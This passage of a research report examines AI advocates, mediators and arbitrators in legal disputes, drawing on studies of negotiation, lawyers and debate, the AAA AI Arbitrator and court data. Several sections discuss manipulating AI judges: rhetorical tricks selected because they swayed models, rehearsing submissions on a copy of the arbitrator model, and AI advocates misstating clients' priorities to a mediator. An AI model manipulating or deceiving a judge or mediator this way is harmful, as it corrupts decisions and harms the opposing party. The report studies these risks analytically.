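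| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

A second aggressive party made matters worse here because any party could block an agreement, whereas in Tullock's contest, equal effort by two equally placed sides leaves their odds unchanged. With another model, GLM-4-Plus, the success rate fell from 71% to 42% with one competing party and to 18% when all competed. Letting the parties change their style during the discussion raised the 18% rate to 44% in a sample of 100 cases, but it made almost no difference with DeepSeek-V3.

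Such failures could cost the contractor money in the kitchen dispute. Suppose a court would award him $12,000, and a trial would cost him $3,000 and the homeowner $2,000. He would then accept any settlement above $9,000, and she would accept any below $14,000. If they settle at $11,500 in 82% of such disputes and go to court in the rest, he ends up with $11,050 on average. If his advocate competes and only 29% settle, he averages $10,450, even if every settlement is at her limit of $14,000. If her advocate also competes and the settlement rate drops to 11%, he averages at most $9,550.

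By these figures, an aggressive advocate costs its own client money. But the simulated parties were acting out an assigned style, and the researchers did not charge them for going to court. An advocate trained to maximize what its client finally receives would probably learn to stop being aggressive before the talks collapsed. Chen and colleagues measured agreement, satisfaction and the risk of litigation, but not the settlement terms, so their results can't show whether competing parties got better deals when they settled.

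It is also uncertain how closely the simulation resembles real mediation. Legal experts compared 20 simulated mediations with other experts' versions and rated the two equal on most points. But the experts' versions were also reconstructions, because mediation is confidential and the database omits what the parties and mediators said to each other.

### What a right to refuse protects

The right to refuse a mediator's proposal, as in the system tested in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, limits what an advocate can gain. With the court costs above, a biased proposal could move the settlement only between $9,000 and $14,000, while an arbitrator could award anything up to $20,000. The stronger advocate therefore still has an advantage in mediation, but a much smaller one.

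The protection is weaker if the mediator also predicts what a court would do. If the contractor's advocate convinces the mediator that a court would award $16,000, and the homeowner believes the prediction, she will accept anything up to $18,000. She can still refuse to settle, but she now expects to do worse in court. She needs her own advocate to estimate her chances independently, and a free chatbot may do this badly.

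Settlements can also include terms that make both sides better off. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, people played an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey, and the two could trade a refund, apologies and the removal of bad reviews. AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for novice human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed most, AI mediation was associated with higher combined scores than human mediation, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Talks failed in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

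The mediators could see how much each side valued each item. The sellers' bonuses depended on the values they had stated, so they had good reason to state them honestly. But an AI advocate in a real dispute may have reason to misstate its client's priorities, for instance by pretending she cares about an apology so that she can demand money for giving it up.

Two such distortions could offset each other in the proposed price and still do harm. Suppose the homeowner most wants her tiles replaced before a family visit, and the contractor, who has a free week, most wants a good review. If both advocates say their clients care only about money, the mediator may propose a fair $12,000 and never suggest the exchange both clients would have preferred, in which the contractor replaces the tiles before the visit and the homeowner writes a good review.

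## Human judges: lawyers, opposing experts and rhetorical tricks

Records from some arbitration systems show what each side gained when rival advocates tried to sway human arbitrators. Some of the most useful records come from New Jersey, where police officers and firefighters could not legally strike. From 1978 to 1995, when a union and a town failed to agree on pay, each made a final offer, and an arbitrator normally had to choose one of the two.

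### What a lawyer was worth

Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, compared 814 of these cases by whether each side had a lawyer or similar outside specialist. They also gathered results from three other kinds of dispute. In the table, "this party" means the party named in the second column.

| Dispute | Result | No lawyers | Lawyer for this party only | Lawyer for the other party only | Lawyers on both sides |
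|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and fire pay, New Jersey | Employer's offer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissal grievances | Union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Money claims, Pittsburgh | Share of claim the plaintiff receives | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| Child custody, California | Mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In every row, a party did better when only it had a lawyer and worse when only the other side did. When both sides had lawyers, the results differed by 4 to 10 points from those when neither did.

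The Pittsburgh claims, which included breach of contract and property damage, are the closest to the kitchen dispute. If the contractor's $20,000 claim followed those averages, he would receive $12,000 with no lawyers, $16,400 if only he had one, $4,800 if only the homeowner did, and $13,000 if both did. But a Pittsburgh plaintiff's lawyer might take a third of the award. If only the contractor had a lawyer, he would then keep about $10,900, less than if neither side had one. With a cheap AI advocate, he would keep nearly all of the $16,400, so he would have more reason to use one first.

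In New Jersey, lawyers were clearly worth their fees. A lawyer on one side moved the arbitrator's idea of a fair raise by more than two percentage points. An extra 1% in pay was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer over time, while a lawyer cost a union about $5,000 and an employer up to $15,000. Even a union with ten members could therefore gain by hiring a lawyer, whether or not the town hired one too. Ashenfelter and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides paid for lawyers and the average result barely changed.

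### How complete the offset was

Ashenfelter and Dahl (2012), in *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, analyzed the same New Jersey system and concluded that one side's gain from hiring an agent disappears fully when the other side also hires one. The two sides' agents had roughly equal and opposite effects, and they found no sign of an extra effect when both were present. But only 61 of the 814 cases had no lawyer on either side, so the true difference between having no lawyers and having one on each side could be anywhere from about 9 points against employers to 17 points in their favor.

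The cases with two agents also included unequal pairs. When Ashenfelter and Dahl separated out the agents who had handled at least 35 cases, the estimated gain from hiring a less experienced agent fell from about 25 points to 18 for employers, and from 23 to 16 for unions. Some agents were evidently better than others, so the near-even average for cases with two agents may hide many individual mismatches, as in the six invented kitchen awards. Ashenfelter and Dahl also found little effect on how much awards varied, but their estimates were too imprecise to show whether having two agents makes outcomes vary more.

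Having agents on both sides became routine only gradually, rising from 31% of cases in 1978 to 82% by the end of the period. Employers were slower to hire them. Over the whole period, unions had agents in 83% of cases and employers in 62%, and unions won about three cases in five. An employer that had lost its previous case, when only the union had an agent, was 26 percentage points more likely to hire one the next time than an employer that had won. If one group of disputants adopts good AI advocates first, it may likewise keep an advantage until the other group has lost often enough to adopt them too.

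### Did the lawyers cause the wins?

The parties decided for themselves whether to hire a lawyer, so those with lawyers may have had stronger cases to begin with. Ashenfelter and colleagues controlled for the two sides' offers and the year of the case, and still found that a lawyer raised a party's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. They argue that this selection matters less in pay disputes than in dismissals, because a lawyer with a weak pay case can persuade the client to make a more reasonable offer, but they acknowledge that their data can't rule it out.

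Ashenfelter and Dahl checked whether agents won mainly by helping their clients get a favorable arbitrator. The estimated gains changed little when they allowed for differences between 42 arbitrators, or when they looked only at the cases decided by one arbitrator, about a tenth of the total. The choice of arbitrator is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these checks don't account for differences in the strength of the cases.

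Selection alone could produce the pattern of cancellation. If lawyers had no influence but took only strong cases, a party with the only lawyer would usually win, and two parties with lawyers would win about equally often because both would have strong cases. The custody figures may reflect this kind of selection. Nearly all the mothers wanted custody, and the fathers who hired lawyers may have been among those who wanted it too. A father's lawyer would then be a sign that custody was disputed as well as a possible cause of the outcome.

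Some evidence suggests that selection isn't the full explanation. As New Jersey employers caught up with unions in hiring lawyers, they won more often. A 10-point rise in their use of lawyers relative to unions went with a 4.7-point rise in their win rate. Ashenfelter and colleagues also cite field experiments that offered lawyers at random, including one in which tenants offered a lawyer had significantly fewer bad outcomes. These experiments support the claim that lawyers help, but they changed only one side's representation, so they don't test whether lawyers on opposing sides offset each other. Suttle and Lillis avoided the selection problem by assigning advocates at random.

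### When a second expert makes jurors distrust both

Lawyers can also answer the other side's expert by calling one of their own. In its *Daubert* ruling on scientific evidence, the US Supreme Court treated opposing experts as an effective safeguard against bad science. This safeguard works only if the second expert discredits unsound testimony more than sound testimony.

Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, used a written trial transcript to test whether an opposing expert helps jurors notice flaws in expert testimony. They varied the quality of the research behind the defense expert's testimony. The prosecution had either no expert, an ordinary opposing expert, or one who specifically addressed the defense expert's methods. An opposing expert made jurors skeptical of all the expert testimony but no better at noticing flaws.

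In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) used three studies to look for the reason. They involved a sexual harassment case, research on the suggestibility of children, and a murder trial. She examined the role of jurors' attitudes and of how experts presented their credentials, then tried several changes meant to correct for both. The ordinary opposing expert again failed as a safeguard. The changes showed some promise, but she concluded that they needed more research.

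This kind of cancellation hurts the party with better evidence. Suppose the homeowner's expert carefully traced the delay to the contractor's crew, while the contractor's expert wrote an impressive but careless report blaming the cabinets. An arbitrator who discounts both reports equally gives neither side an advantage, but also ignores the one reliable account of the delay. The award then depends on what the arbitrator already believed about delays. Similarly, when the nine face-cream sellers made identical claims, the models went back to the familiar brand.

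Unlike these jurors, the capable judge models in Elasky and colleagues' experiment became more accurate with a critic, not just more skeptical. But those judges could work through the problems themselves. A model can't inspect a subfloor, so it might be in much the same position as a juror when weighing expert evidence about one.

### Equal frames and stronger frames

Two advocates who agree on the facts can still disagree about which ones matter most. Political scientists call this choice of emphasis a frame. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) studied frames for two issues, urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. On the rally, for example, one side could stress free speech and the other public safety. The researchers first tested how strong people found each frame, then varied which frames participants read.

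When opposing frames were equally strong, their effects largely canceled out, and opinions stayed close to those of people who had read neither. When one frame was stronger, it usually prevailed, even if participants saw the weaker one more often. A weak frame sometimes moved people toward the strong one it was meant to counter.

In the kitchen dispute, the contractor might present the case as being about a customer who changed her mind halfway through, while the homeowner might complain mainly that he was rude. Repeating that complaint would probably not help her, and she would do better to present the case as being about a professional who laid tile on a damp floor. Choosing the frame is part of an advocate's skill, and a free chatbot may do it well or badly.

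Timing also affects people's judgments. Chong and Druckman's later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), found that people who received competing messages at different times tended to favor the more recent one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. This fading doesn't occur in a model that reads both submissions together, although position bias can still lead it to favor one of them.

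### Rhetorical tricks in AI-written debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which AI advocates argued before human judges. Researchers at Brown University used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom earlier readers had often blamed. Each described the case, made its argument and then gave a rebuttal. Both had access to the whole story and were instructed not to invent facts.

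The researchers produced 68 debates. Four were ordinary debates, and in the other 64, one side used a trick:

- **Anchoring:** the debater kept returning to a fact from its opening as the standard for judging everything else.
- **Fallacies:** it used faulty reasoning, such as presenting only two possibilities when there were more.
- **Jargon:** it described ordinary evidence in legal or technical language.
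- **Verbosity:** it made a longer argument with an additional supporting reason.

The analysis included 369 participants, who each judged one debate. On average, a trick moved their choices 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. Verbosity is only partly a trick, since a second reason with supporting facts gives a judge more to consider.

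Six AI models had first judged every debate, and the researchers kept a tricked version only if at least one model switched toward the tricked side and none switched away; otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore apply to tricks that had already worked on a model, and an untested trick might do less. This makes the result more relevant to advocates who test drafts on a model, and it suggests that some of what sways models also sways people. The study had no comparison group of unselected debates, so the size of the selection's effect is unknown.

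In the final debates with tricks, the models chose the side with the tricks in 75% of their verdicts, and people chose it in 59% of theirs. The selection guaranteed that the tricks would work on at least one of these models, so the gap doesn't show that people are harder to fool. The researchers had planned to compare human and model judges but dropped that analysis.

### Why two tricks might not cancel

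No debate had tricks on both sides, so the experiment can't show directly whether the tricks would cancel out. The participants' choices give some reason to doubt that they would.

| Debate | Participants | Chose the first speaker's side |
|---|---|---|
| No tricks | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker uses a trick | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker uses a trick | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6-point effect is half of the difference between the last two rows. Compared with the ordinary debates, a trick by the second speaker lowered the first speaker's win rate by 21 points, but a trick by the first speaker didn't measurably raise it. If both effects added up, the first speaker would win about 46% of debates with tricks on both sides, down from 71%. The study's statistical model would predict complete cancellation, but only because it assumes that tricks help both speakers equally. The figure for ordinary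 debates comes from just 72 people and four debates, so the imbalance could be smaller than it looks.

The opponent also had no chance to answer the trick. When the researchers added a trick, they rewrote only that side's arguments and rebuttals and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent might have pointed out a false choice or an empty technical term if it had seen one. Because neither debater responds to the other's exact words, researchers could easily test what happens when both sides use tricks by combining tricked speeches from both sides of the published debates and giving them to new judges.

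These debates were also hard to judge. Participants found the culprit about 52% of the time, far below the 88% that human judges reached in Khan and colleagues' debates. People who can't tell which side is right may be especially open to tricks.

Noticing a trick didn't help participants find the culprit. After giving their verdicts, 30% of those who had read a tricked debate correctly identified the biased side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate, at 52% and 51%. Like the jurors with two experts, they seem to have distrusted an argument without becoming better at judging the case. They may also have rejected the side first, and then been quicker to call it biased.

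Longer messages gave AI an advantage over human persuaders too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters who had coaching and cash incentives. In conversations about British policy, the AI moved people's views 4.1 points further than the debaters. It wrote far more per message, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Each conversation had only one persuader, so the study doesn't show how much an opponent could undo. But it suggests that strict word limits could help a homeowner who writes her own letter against a contractor with an AI advocate, at least before a human arbitrator.

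### From human judges to models

The basic pattern in the lawyer studies probably carries over to models, since nothing in it requires a human arbitrator. An advocate gains most when the other side has none, and two similar advocates leave the average result near where it started. The New Jersey results also don't suggest that human arbitrators are harder to sway than AI judges. When only one side had a lawyer, that side won 71% of the time if it was the employer and 81% if it was the union, an average of 76%. The stronger AI advocate in Suttle and Lillis's trials won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. But the gap between a lawyer and no lawyer is probably wider than the gap between two AI models, and selection may have raised the New Jersey figure.

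New Jersey's system had a protection that a single AI arbitrator would lack. The state gave both sides the same list of seven arbitrators, and each side struck three names and ranked the rest. An arbitrator who obviously favored one side would have had trouble getting work. Lawyers also couldn't rehearse thousands of arguments on a copy of the chosen arbitrator. The lawyer studies are therefore evidence about ordinary advocacy but offer little reassurance about judge hacking.

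Final-offer arbitration also discourages exaggeration, because an extreme offer is likely to lose to a moderate one. An arbitration body could use the same rule with an AI arbitrator. The Pittsburgh arbitrators could award any share of a claim, and their results were similar on average, so the offset doesn't seem to depend on this rule. But an average can't show whether the rule makes individual awards less extreme.

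Specific tricks are less likely to transfer from human judges to AI judges. Verbosity might work on a person but fail with Gemini 3 Pro, which favored advocates who made fewer arguments. The first speaker's advantage in the detective debates also doesn't reliably predict how models will behave, since some favor the first party and others the second. Presenting a case to the same judge in both orders works only for models, because a person can't forget the first reading.

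The New Jersey finding most relevant to mediation is that from 1978 to 1983, employers with lawyers offered raises more than half a percentage point higher than employers without them, which brought the two sides closer together. The effect disappeared in later years. Ashenfelter and colleagues suggest that the lawyers had corrected their clients' unrealistic expectations. An AI advocate might help a mediator in the same way by telling the contractor he was unlikely to get $18,000. But the New Jersey records cover only disputes that the parties had failed to settle, so they leave out those that good advice helped settle.

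## Field evidence: courts and arbitration where parties use AI

There is no well-documented dispute in which both parties used AI advocates and a model alone gave a binding decision. The closest service in operation is the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, whose awards need a human arbitrator's signature. Courts offer far more cases to study, but human judges decide them. Current guidance forbids US federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026).

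### A model drafts the award and a person signs it

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI-led arbitration service in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. It trained the system on its own construction awards. Both sides must agree to take part, and the claimant pays $2,500 to file under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026).

The claimant files a submission, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. The AI summarizes each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summaries. The AI then analyzes the key issues and drafts an award with brief reasons, but the parties don't see the analysis or the draft. A human arbitrator, whom the system picks from the AAA's roster, may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

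The summaries may reduce the advantage of the side whose advocate writes better. In the American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, Bridget McCormack, then its president, said the system restates a party's claims, evidence and legal grounds, even when the original is poorly written, and asks the party whether the restatement is right. If the draft award relies mainly on these restatements, the contractor's lawyerly prose should count for less. But a summary can't supply a fact that nobody submitted. The AI and the human arbitrator consider only what the parties file, and the rules give neither side a way to demand the other's documents, so the moisture reading could stay in the contractor's records.

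As the claimant, the contractor would also have the last word. His reply may include new exhibits, and the homeowner gets no further submission unless she has paid $2,500 to bring a counterclaim. Even then, she may answer only what he says about the counterclaim. Otherwise, she can only comment on the AI's summaries. Debate experiments found little benefit from extra rounds, but in them neither side could produce a document the other had never seen.

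The rules set no limit on length and don't require parties to disclose AI use. They also offer a non-binding version, which resembles evaluative mediation because the arbitrator's award is only advice and the homeowner could refuse a proposed $16,000.

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the American Arbitration Association (AAA) service had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The AAA's June and July updates don't report an award either, although its July *Release Notes* mention a fault in the emails that follow a final award. The AAA had promised to add more industries, more types of dispute and larger claims during 2026, but in July the service still took only money claims and offered no binding arbitration in California.

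On its product page, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises resolution that is 20–25% faster and costs that are 35–45% lower. It published similar figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing, so they don't come from a record of real awards. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA has also claimed a reduction from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, which would be a cut of 40–50%. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right or whether the party with the better advocate wins more often.

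Human review may correct some of an advocate's influence on the draft, but the reviewer reads the same submissions as the model, so a misleading file may mislead both. The July notes also report a fix to the review process, which had let arbitrators go on to set the amount of an award without finishing their required feedback on the key issues.

Some arbitrators may already rely on ordinary chatbots. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing side accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute, but a federal court dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the accusation. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI. Because arbitration is confidential, nobody knows how common the practice is.

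### Practicing on the arbitrator's reasoning

In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision without the other's involvement. In its announcement, the AAA (2026) said the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as its AI Arbitrator. The user uploads material for both sides, and no human arbitrator reviews the result. One purpose is to help users refine their legal or negotiation strategy, according to LawNext's *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026).

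The simulator could let the contractor test his drafts on the AAA's own system instead of on a similar model. But he would have to guess what the homeowner will submit, and he couldn't simulate the person who reviews the draft award. Optimizing a submission takes many runs, so the price and any limit on repeated use also matter.

The simulator also has an honest use. A contractor who learns that his claim is worth about $12,000 may stop demanding $18,000, much as some New Jersey employers made more realistic offers once they had lawyers. The homeowner could also learn what her case is worth, but only if she knows about the tool and can afford it.

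### More people in court without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for years, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to about 41,500. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and hardly appeared in others, such as patents.

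More people got into court, but they rarely won. The table shows how self-represented cases ended when they ended within 180 days.

| Outcome for the self-represented party | Before generative AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clear win | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Clear loss | 19% | 13% |
| Settlement | 20% | 23% |
| Dismissal by the judge | 60% | 63% |

A dismissal is usually a defeat for the plaintiff too. Losses and dismissals together fell only from 79% to 76%. But because there were about twice as many cases, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. AI may therefore have helped hundreds more people get a settlement without much improving the odds in each case. The court records don't show what the settlements were worth.

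Steady averages can also hide an improvement. Suppose AI raised the settlement rate of people who would have sued anyway from 20% to 26%, and drew an equal number of new plaintiffs who settled 20% of the time. The overall rate would be 23%, as it was in the data. Shah and Levy found little sign that the quality of cases had changed, but outcomes alone can't distinguish better advocacy from a different mix of claims.

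*The New Pro Se* (2026) comes closer to measuring individual use of AI by linking 12,842 self-represented complaints to their outcomes. Excluding complaints on standard forms, software flagged a net 13.9% of recent complaints as consistent with AI drafting. The flagged complaints cited more authorities but were no more likely to win. They were more likely to be dismissed, and their cases ended at earlier stages. They also came disproportionately from first-time filers, who may have had weaker cases, so the study doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's chances.

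### How much of the increase is due to AI?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy can't prove AI caused the rise in filings. It points out that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. In 2025, federal agencies also cut back on enforcement, which left more people to bring their own cases. Shah and Levy don't claim to estimate AI's causal effect. They say only that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played a role.

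Neither alternative explains the whole pattern. People who fall behind on their debts mostly become defendants, and the yearly number of self-represented defendants fell from about 4,650 to 3,900 while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. The retreat from enforcement came too late to explain the first jump in the self-represented share, from 11.4% to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. Georgetown Law raises a stronger objection, reading the paper's own data as showing that the share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. If that is right, hard times can produce a large increase without AI, and the earlier period was less stable than Shah and Levy suggest.

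The second dispute concerns AI-detection software. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector called Pangram on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that the accuracy study behind the choice of Pangram did not cover legal text. It also objects that such tools can wrongly flag the writing of people working in a second language and can miss paraphrased AI text.

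The older complaints partly answer the first objection. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, so it seldom mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI. If it missed some AI text, 18% would be an underestimate. But the sample includes complaints by lawyers as well as by people without one, although Georgetown Law describes all 1,600 as self-represented filings. The detector results are good evidence that AI writing has reached the courts, but they can't show how much of it came from self-represented plaintiffs.

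### More work for the same result

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes what legal work produces, such as motions and briefs, from what clients want, such as a favorable settlement. A client's result often depends on how good her lawyer is relative to the other side's. If AI makes both lawyers more productive, each has to do more to get the same result as before. The contest model leads to the same conclusion.

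Curl and colleagues' main precedent is discovery, the stage at which American litigants demand documents from each other. Computers made files easier to search, which could have made discovery cheaper, but there were also far more files. Each side could raise the other's costs by demanding too much or by hiding a useful page among useless ones. One association of defense lawyers estimated that parties produced more than a thousand pages for every page that appeared at trial. Among Fortune 200 companies, average yearly spending on larger cases rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little evidence to tell how much of this increase was caused by digitization.

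The federal records partly fit the argument. By the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up 38% from before generative AI. A case in which both sides had lawyers generated 22.5, up 23%. Self-represented cases took about as long as before, and their outcomes changed little.

However, these figures compare two kinds of case, not the two sides of one case. Entries in a self-represented case include the opposing lawyer's filings and the judge's orders, so the counts don't show which side is writing more or whether one side is responding to the other. The growth was also uneven, with entries per self-represented case rising by 48% in the simpler types of case but barely changing in the complex types.

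The increase in cases is so far much smaller than some forecasts. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Total federal civil filings in the 2025 fiscal year were about 14% above their earlier average.

More work could also change who wins by wearing one side down. Curl and colleagues note that a party facing higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. If the contractor files a thousand pages, a homeowner who has to read them herself may give up, but a homeowner with a capable AI advocate can have it search them in minutes. Cheap AI therefore strengthens or weakens this tactic depending on whether both sides have it.

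### When one side had no help at all

The argument about relative quality works best when both parties already contest the case. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants in American debt collection suits lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit and responding isn't complicated. A defendant who would otherwise have defaulted forces the collector to prove the debt by responding, which is a different kind of change from making a slightly better argument.

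Suppose a collector sues 100 people, 70 of them don't answer, and 15 of those 70 have a complete defense, such as having already paid. These figures are invented, except for the 70. If a free AI tool gets all 70 to respond, those 15 should win, and a better AI on the collector's side can do little to rebut a genuine receipt. The other 55 may still lose, or may settle for less. The 15 gain because a decisive fact reaches the court, so further spending by the collector doesn't cancel their gain, whereas it might cancel a gain from better prose.

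The Pittsburgh arbitrations also suggest that having an advocate can help a party a lot when the other side already has one, even if later improvements to both sides' advocates cancel out.

Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court still won less than 1% of the time. They were already taking part before AI, so a drafting tool helped them less than it would help a defendant who otherwise wouldn't answer the lawsuit. Many probably also faced experienced lawyers, and better writing can't win a claim that the law doesn't recognize. So the federal figures are a poor guide to how much AI could help debt defendants, most of whom are in state courts.

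Two things could prevent that benefit. First, companies that offer AI legal help risk breaking rules against practicing law without a license. Upsolve, a nonprofit that trained volunteers to help people fill in a debt-suit response form, had a court order protecting it from New York's rules, but an appeals court threw the order out. Second, collectors can use AI to file more suits. Georgetown Law cites evidence that corporate filers already use it in debt cases. If collectors adopt AI faster than defendants do, default judgments could increase even while free help is available.

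### Proposals to even the sides

A forum could give both parties the same advocate model. That would prevent matches as unequal as GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, and Khan and colleagues' debates suggest that verdicts can be more accurate when the debaters on both sides are more skilled. But the model would have to perform equally well for claimants and respondents, unlike Qwen3-Max, which bargained much better as a buyer than as a seller. Two copies may also overlook the same page of an attachment, and using the same model wouldn't make up for a homeowner's missing records.

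The rule would also be hard to enforce, because the contractor could paste the official draft into his paid product and submit the improved version. A forum could more easily offer a free, competent advocate to anyone who wants one and let parties use something else. That wouldn't remove the gap between the parties' advocates, but it would most help people who would otherwise send little or nothing, for whom the evidence of benefit is strongest.

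A panel of different models would make it harder to tailor a submission to one model's tendencies, and some of the models' biases about length and order should offset each other. Carro and colleagues' mixed panels also improved during discussion. But a submission that misleads one model may mislead the others, and a majority vote can increase the stronger advocate's advantage. A panel therefore protects better against the biases of a single model than against a persuasive opponent.

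Curl and colleagues discuss neutral experts, whom American judges can already appoint at the parties' shared expense. In the kitchen dispute, such an expert could test the subfloor, which neither AI advocate can do. This would directly address the problem Levett and Kovera found, that a second partisan expert made jurors distrust both. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory suggests that a neutral investigator may have less reason than two partisans to keep looking for evidence. A more immediate drawback is that an inspection could cost a good part of a $20,000 claim.

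They also suggest AI arbitration as an optional alternative to court, partly because it would let researchers compare AI and human decisions. That comparison would need care because, when both sides have to agree to use the AI, the cases it hears will differ from those it doesn't. For example, the parties most eager to propose AI arbitration may be those with excellent AI advocates. Consent may also be weak where a company writes arbitration into a standard contract. The AAA expects its tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government. In those disputes, one side often has many more cases to learn from.

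### What no dataset records

No dataset yet combines each party's use of AI with decisions made by an AI model. Shah and Levy ran their detector on only the complaint in each case. *The New Pro Se* links AI-flagged complaints to outcomes, but it covers only one side's AI use, and human judges made the decisions.

The AAA could more easily collect this information. For each case that reaches an award, its platform handles both sides' submissions, the model's draft and the human arbitrator's final version. Comparing the draft with the final version would show how often the arbitrator changes the result and which party benefits. But the AAA keeps its cases confidential, and its rules don't require parties to say what software they used.

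Detection software couldn't fill that gap. It might detect that a model wrote the contractor's letter, but not how heavily he had optimized it. It would also miss the use of an AI advocate that chose which exhibits to send if the contractor did the writing himself.
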